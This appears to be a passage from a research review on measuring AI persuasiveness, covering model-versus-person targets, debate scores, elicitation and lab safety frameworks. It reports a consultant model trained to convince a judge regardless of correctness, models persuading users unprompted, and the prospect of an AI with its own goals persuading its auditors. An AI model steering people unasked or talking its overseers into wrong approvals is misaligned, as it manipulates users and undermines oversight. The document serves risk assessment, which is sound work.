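Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a persuader's score against model targets predicted its effect on people. Scores that ranked persuaders correctly would be useful even if they got the sizes of the effects wrong.

Bozdag and colleagues report that their automated ranking of a few models agrees with an earlier ranking based on people. This is encouraging, but the agreement could easily be luck, since two unrelated rankings of three models match one time in six. If the models differ widely in general ability, almost any reasonable test will put them in the same order. Comparing several strong models is harder, and it is the comparison most developers care about.

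Moore and colleagues give reasons for doubt. They compared three kinds of simulated target. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second also had a description of how beliefs about the topic depend on each other. The third kept a probability for each of these beliefs and updated the probabilities by a fixed rule after every message, using a language model only to interpret messages and write replies.

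They then had a deliberately bad persuader repeat a single sentence, either that the claim was true or that it was false. The two prompt-based targets moved 8 and 10 points more, on a 100-point scale, in response to this bare assertion than in response to GPT-5's arguments. The rule-based target moved 7 points less.

The choice of target also changed the ranking of persuaders. In a comparison with five leading models, the bad persuader came second of six against the ordinary target, first against the one with the extra description, and last against the rule-based one. Using either of the first two targets to choose or train a persuader could reward mere repetition.

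Moore and colleagues didn't test the bare assertion on people, though it seems obvious that people would find it less convincing than GPT-5. It's also unclear whether their rule-based target behaves much more like a person than the other two targets do. GPT-5.4 rated the rule-based target's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 65 for those of the other two targets. But when the researchers used the three targets to predict the final beliefs of particular people, the average errors were almost identical, at 0.143, 0.145 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

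In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o shifted its position further than the participants it debated, which also suggests that models yield more readily than people. But GPT-4o was defending an assigned position, and people may also give up an assigned position more easily than one they hold.

Careful prompting can't remove every difference between people and model targets. A model target doesn't get bored while it waits 90 seconds for a reply. It has no memory of the debate beyond the transcript, so it can't show how much of a change would last ten months. It also has no money of its own to donate. Checks on private answers and choices can make a model's score a more trustworthy measure of that model, but they can't remove these differences.

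A direct test would use the same persuaders, with the same prompts and claims, on both model targets and people, and compare the two rankings. It would need a fair number of persuaders, because the correlation between the two sets of effects would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant with five persuaders, and 0.63 with ten. At least one persuader should be deliberately poor, like the one that only repeats the claim, because results differed most between simulated targets for that persuader.

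The test would also need about 700 people per persuader to reliably detect a difference of 3 points between two persuaders, if individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Ten persuaders would require about 7,000 conversations, less than half the number in the attitude experiments with debaters and canvassers. Without such a test, a high score against model targets is a good reason to try a persuader on people, but it can't be used to predict how much their attitudes will change.

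## From scores to a judgement of persuasion risk

A model can win most of its debates and still pose little risk. Its persuasive ability does harm only if someone uses it or the model tries to persuade people unprompted. The persuader also needs access to people, enough contact with them at a low enough cost, and an effect that lasts until they act. Debate scores don't measure any of these conditions.

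### What harm requires besides capability

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A chatbot that favoured one side could influence them without anyone running a campaign.

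Human labour used to limit how many people a campaign could talk to. The same study paid its professional canvassers £140 an hour. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, and 100,000 of them cost about £3.3 million. Online workers at £12 an hour would cost £280,000, but they were less persuasive. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation at very little cost, and it can hold many conversations at once.

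How long a persuasive effect must last depends on the harm. A fraudster needs it to last only until the victim pays, but a political campaign needs it to last until the vote. Most of the effect on attitudes had faded after some months. If one in ten people a campaign contacts completes a conversation, a remaining effect of 1.9 points averages only 0.19 points over everyone contacted. Repeated conversations could raise that figure, but only if their effects add up.

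These conditions are easier to meet when the target is another model, because developers connect the models to each other, the models exchange messages all day, and a persuaded agent may act within seconds.

### What each score supports

| Score | What a high value supports | What it doesn't support | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus rate | These debaters usually end on the same answer | That either side persuaded the other, or that the answer is right | Reconsideration and position-only controls; an answer key where one exists |
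| Self-alignment rate | When they agree, it is usually on this debater's starting position | That the debater wins often, argues well or holds its view in deadlocks | Overall win rate; counts of losses and deadlocks; a range of opponents |
| Efficiency (fewer turns is better) | Debates that reach agreement do so quickly | That agreement is common, or that the arguments were strong | Share of deadlocks; consensus by turn; the same figures for the controls |
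| Overall win rate | Opponents often end up on this debater's starting position | That its arguments moved them, or that it would move people | Controls; both sides of every question; a randomized experiment on people |
| Normalized change in agreement | Targets moved a large part of the way towards the claim | That many switched sides, or that they will act differently | Absolute changes; controls; private answers; a choice with consequences |

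Even with all the evidence in the last column, an experimenter knows only what the model can do and how easily it can be persuaded. A judgement about risk also requires facts about deployment, such as who can use the model, how many people it reaches and which safeguards apply.

### A model that moves others, and one that gives way

One debate can reveal two opposite risks. In the wedding debate, B's persuasiveness may endanger the people and models it talks to, and A's readiness to give way may endanger whoever relies on A. A company that uses A to approve invoices should worry about how often a supplier's agent talks A into approving a bad payment. A regulator concerned about elections should worry more about B's persuasiveness.

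The self-alignment rate is a poor guide to either risk because it can be high for several reasons. In this invented example, three models each hold 100 debates and get the same rate.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins / losses / deadlocks | 60 / 20 / 20 | 15 / 5 / 80 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Self-alignment rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Wins in the position-only control | 25 | 12 | 56 |
| Wins against a tougher opponent | 45 | 10 | 15 |

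P is good at persuading. It won 60 debates with arguments and 25 by only stating its position, and it still won often against an opponent that was harder to persuade. Q mainly holds its position, since four fifths of its debates ended in deadlock. R's opponent was easy to persuade. R won almost as often by only stating its position (56 debates) as with arguments (60), and it won only 15 when its opponent was harder to persuade.

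Soft opponents occur in practice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), a model argued for one of two answers to a question about a short story. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read the story and heard no argument for the other answer. The model argued for the right answer only half the time, yet the judge agreed with it 72% of the time, so at least 22% of the judge's decisions endorsed a wrong answer.

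Arnesen and colleagues then trained the judge on human decisions to make it less agreeable, after which it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time. The two figures may come from slightly different versions of the consultant, but most of the drop is probably due to the change in the judge.

A low score can be just as ambiguous. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes 192 debates about British politics among 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. A debate ended when one side conceded its opponent's original claim or withdrew its own. If neither had happened after 40 turns, the debate counted as a draw. Crowdworkers also read short excerpts and chose the speaker they found more persuasive.

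The nine AI systems took the top nine places in the crowdworkers' ranking but did substantially worse in the ranking by debates won. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. But if conceding loses the debate, a system that concedes too readily will rank low even if its arguments are good. The crowdworkers' choices show which speaker they found convincing, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

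A model that never yields isn't safe either, because nobody can correct it when it is wrong. Safety depends on which arguments a model yields to. In most jobs, a model that yields to 60% of correct arguments and 10% of wrong ones is safer than one that yields to none, although the second would look more resistant in a test that uses only false claims. A test should therefore report both percentages.

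### Why a test can understate persuasive ability

Someone who wants to misuse a model may work harder than its testers did to bring out the most it can do, for example with better prompts, additional tools or further training. Without this work, called elicitation, a low score may only mean that the testers put in little effort.

Arnesen and colleagues showed how much training could add, even with a small model. Their consultant was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which they first trained on transcripts of debates. They then trained it to convince the judge:

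1. The consultant wrote two alternative speeches at the same point in a conversation.
2. The judge's confidence in the consultant's answer at the end gave each speech a score.
3. Training made the consultant more likely to write speeches like the one with the higher score.

After two rounds of this, the consultant convinced the judge 52% of the time (50% in another passage of the paper), up from 36%. Anyone who tested only the earlier version would have missed an improvement of about 15 points.

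The increase in acceptance is more notable than its final level. A well-calibrated judge should accept the consultant's answer about half the time, because the consultant is right half the time. But as the consultant became more convincing, the judge accepted its answers more often with no change in accuracy, so acceptance must have risen about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

Training can also make a model look more persuasive than it is. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same consultants, its results correlated at only 0.51 with those of the judge used in training, compared with 0.98 for models trained to debate an opponent. The consultants seem to have learned partly what worked on one judge, so experimenters should train against one target and measure the result on others.

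With training, the debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that decline was barely significant. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters were fully trained. The consultant is the more relevant case for assessing the risk to chatbot users, because a user usually hears only one side.

Those models are from 2024, but newer experiments on people also show that the setup can hide a model's ability to persuade. Limits on message length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, and changing only the strategy in the prompt changed how many people signed petitions. The persona debates had a word limit and no instruction to persuade, so their scores are very weak evidence of how persuasive those models could have been.

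Refusals can hide a model's ability to persuade, as they did for GPT-5.6-Sol when it corrected false claims instead of arguing for them. Robinson and colleagues removed their models' content filters so that the models would debate political topics freely. A good test of capability tries several strategies, sets generous length limits, and reports refusals separately. The result is still a lower bound, because someone may later find a better prompt.

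### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Elicitation shows what a model can do when prompted to do it, while propensity is what it does by default. Poungpeth compared the two by simulating 6,000 conversations with five models, some with an instruction to persuade and some without. The topics came from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations.

Without the instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same topics. Chatbot replies tend to be longer, which gives them more room to include at least one. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the comments.

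When instructed to persuade, the models relied even more on logic and on framing (presenting facts in a way that favours a conclusion). Invitations to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. A debate test that tells a model to persuade will therefore give a misleading picture of its ordinary conversations.

The audit also shows that propensity depends on the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Such encouragement may be kind and appropriate, but Poungpeth warns that it could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help.

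The audit can't show how often this happens. The users were simulated, another model identified the techniques, and a reply can use a technique without persuading anyone. A stronger test would measure whether real people's views shift after they talk to a model that hasn't been told to persuade them. The spoken conversations about feminism came close to this test, and GPT-4o shifted people's views slightly even when it had no assigned position.

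Capability and propensity need different remedies. If a model persuades only on request, its developer can restrict the requests. If it steers people by default, restricting requests won't help, so the developer has to change the model's behaviour.

### Thresholds and tests

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation in September 2025, meaning the point at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this level exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in additional severe harm.

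"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. A debate between two models can't provide that comparison, however large the winner's lead. The experimenter needs a comparison group of people who get their information without generative AI.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment with such a group. The researchers randomly assigned people to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without explicit instructions. They recorded people's attitudes before and after, as well as their behaviour. They also measured both how well manipulation worked and how often the model attempted it, which is sensible because neither reliably predicts the other.

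Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind representative on a new set of manipulation tests that includes human participants. The framework describes its early-warning tests only in general terms and doesn't name model-to-model debate as a test for manipulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, a beta, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

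According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The announcement also doesn't list persuasion as an area for further research. The updated framework therefore has no persuasion threshold to compare test results against, whether the tests use people or other models.

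Both documents may soon matter less. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes a new edition built around five values, including "Facilitate human agency". In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Concerns about cybersecurity prompted that revision, so it may not bring persuasion back into the framework.

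The evidence on Anthropic is older. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the second version of OpenAI's framework, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other labs lacked a persuasion category. Google has since added one, so his remark is weak evidence of any company's current policy.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code is voluntary, as the chairs who led the drafting explain, but it offers a way to comply with legal obligations for the most advanced models.

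The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines quality standards that apply to a persuasion test like any other:

| Standard | What it would mean for a debate test |
|---|---|
| Internal validity: results are accurate within the test | Enough debates, control runs, varied prompts, and people reading the transcripts |
| External validity: results can stand in for behaviour outside the test | Evidence that scores against models predict effects on people |
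| Reproducibility: others can get consistent results | Published prompts, code, model versions and stopping rules |
| Elicitation: the test brings out the full range of what the model can do | Several strategies, and versions with few or no safeguards |

Debates between models can have high internal validity and reproducibility, because an experimenter can repeat them cheaply under controlled conditions. Their external validity is weaker. A provider could use them as supporting evidence, but would have trouble using them alone to defend a claim that a model is safe for the public.

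### Should developers track persuasion?

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails, but the last is the most likely, because opinions usually change gradually, other people can argue back, and the measured effects of single conversations mostly fade. Google similarly recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level, because the harm would develop more slowly and society has some defences.

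Persuasion is also hard to separate from usefulness. Conversations with AI can lead people into conspiracy beliefs or out of them, and the same skill can raise money for a charity or a fraudster. Much of AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come from making more factual claims, which is what people want from a chatbot. A capability threshold would treat all these uses alike, while a rule against political campaigning at least targets a particular use. It's unclear where to set the threshold, since nobody has established how large an effect on a rating scale amounts to severe harm.

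But a persuasive effect can cause permanent damage even if it fades. A voter can't take back a ballot, and a fraud victim may never recover the money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also raises the possibility that an AI system with goals of its own could persuade the people responsible for auditing it. A single wrong approval might be enough to cause such damage, and a ban on political campaigning wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion.

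Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards during development. One that reaches "High" must have them before release, whereas investigations of misuse can start only after someone has misused the model. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thinks OpenAI may now regard persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. But outsiders can't test a model before its release unless the developer gives them access.

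Mowshowitz objected to dropping persuasion entirely, and he rejects defending only against dangers we can describe in detail. Taken literally, his principle would justify tracking almost anything, but the case for tracking persuasion is stronger than for most risks because experiments have already measured language models' advantage over human experts.

The case for tracking is stronger if tracking means measuring regularly and matching safeguards to the results. Google's exploratory level shows that a developer can do this without the strictest security. The objections about slow harm and useful applications are good reasons to use lighter safeguards, but not to stop measuring.

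Model-to-model debates could make the measurement cheaper. Google already allows for lighter, automated tests to check whether a later version of a model remains below a threshold. A developer could run a full experiment on people with one version, use debates to compare each new version with it, and repeat the human experiment when the score clearly rises. The developer would first need to show that changes in the debate score had matched changes in the effect on people for earlier versions. Otherwise, the score might stay flat only because the model targets didn't respond to an improvement that would affect people.
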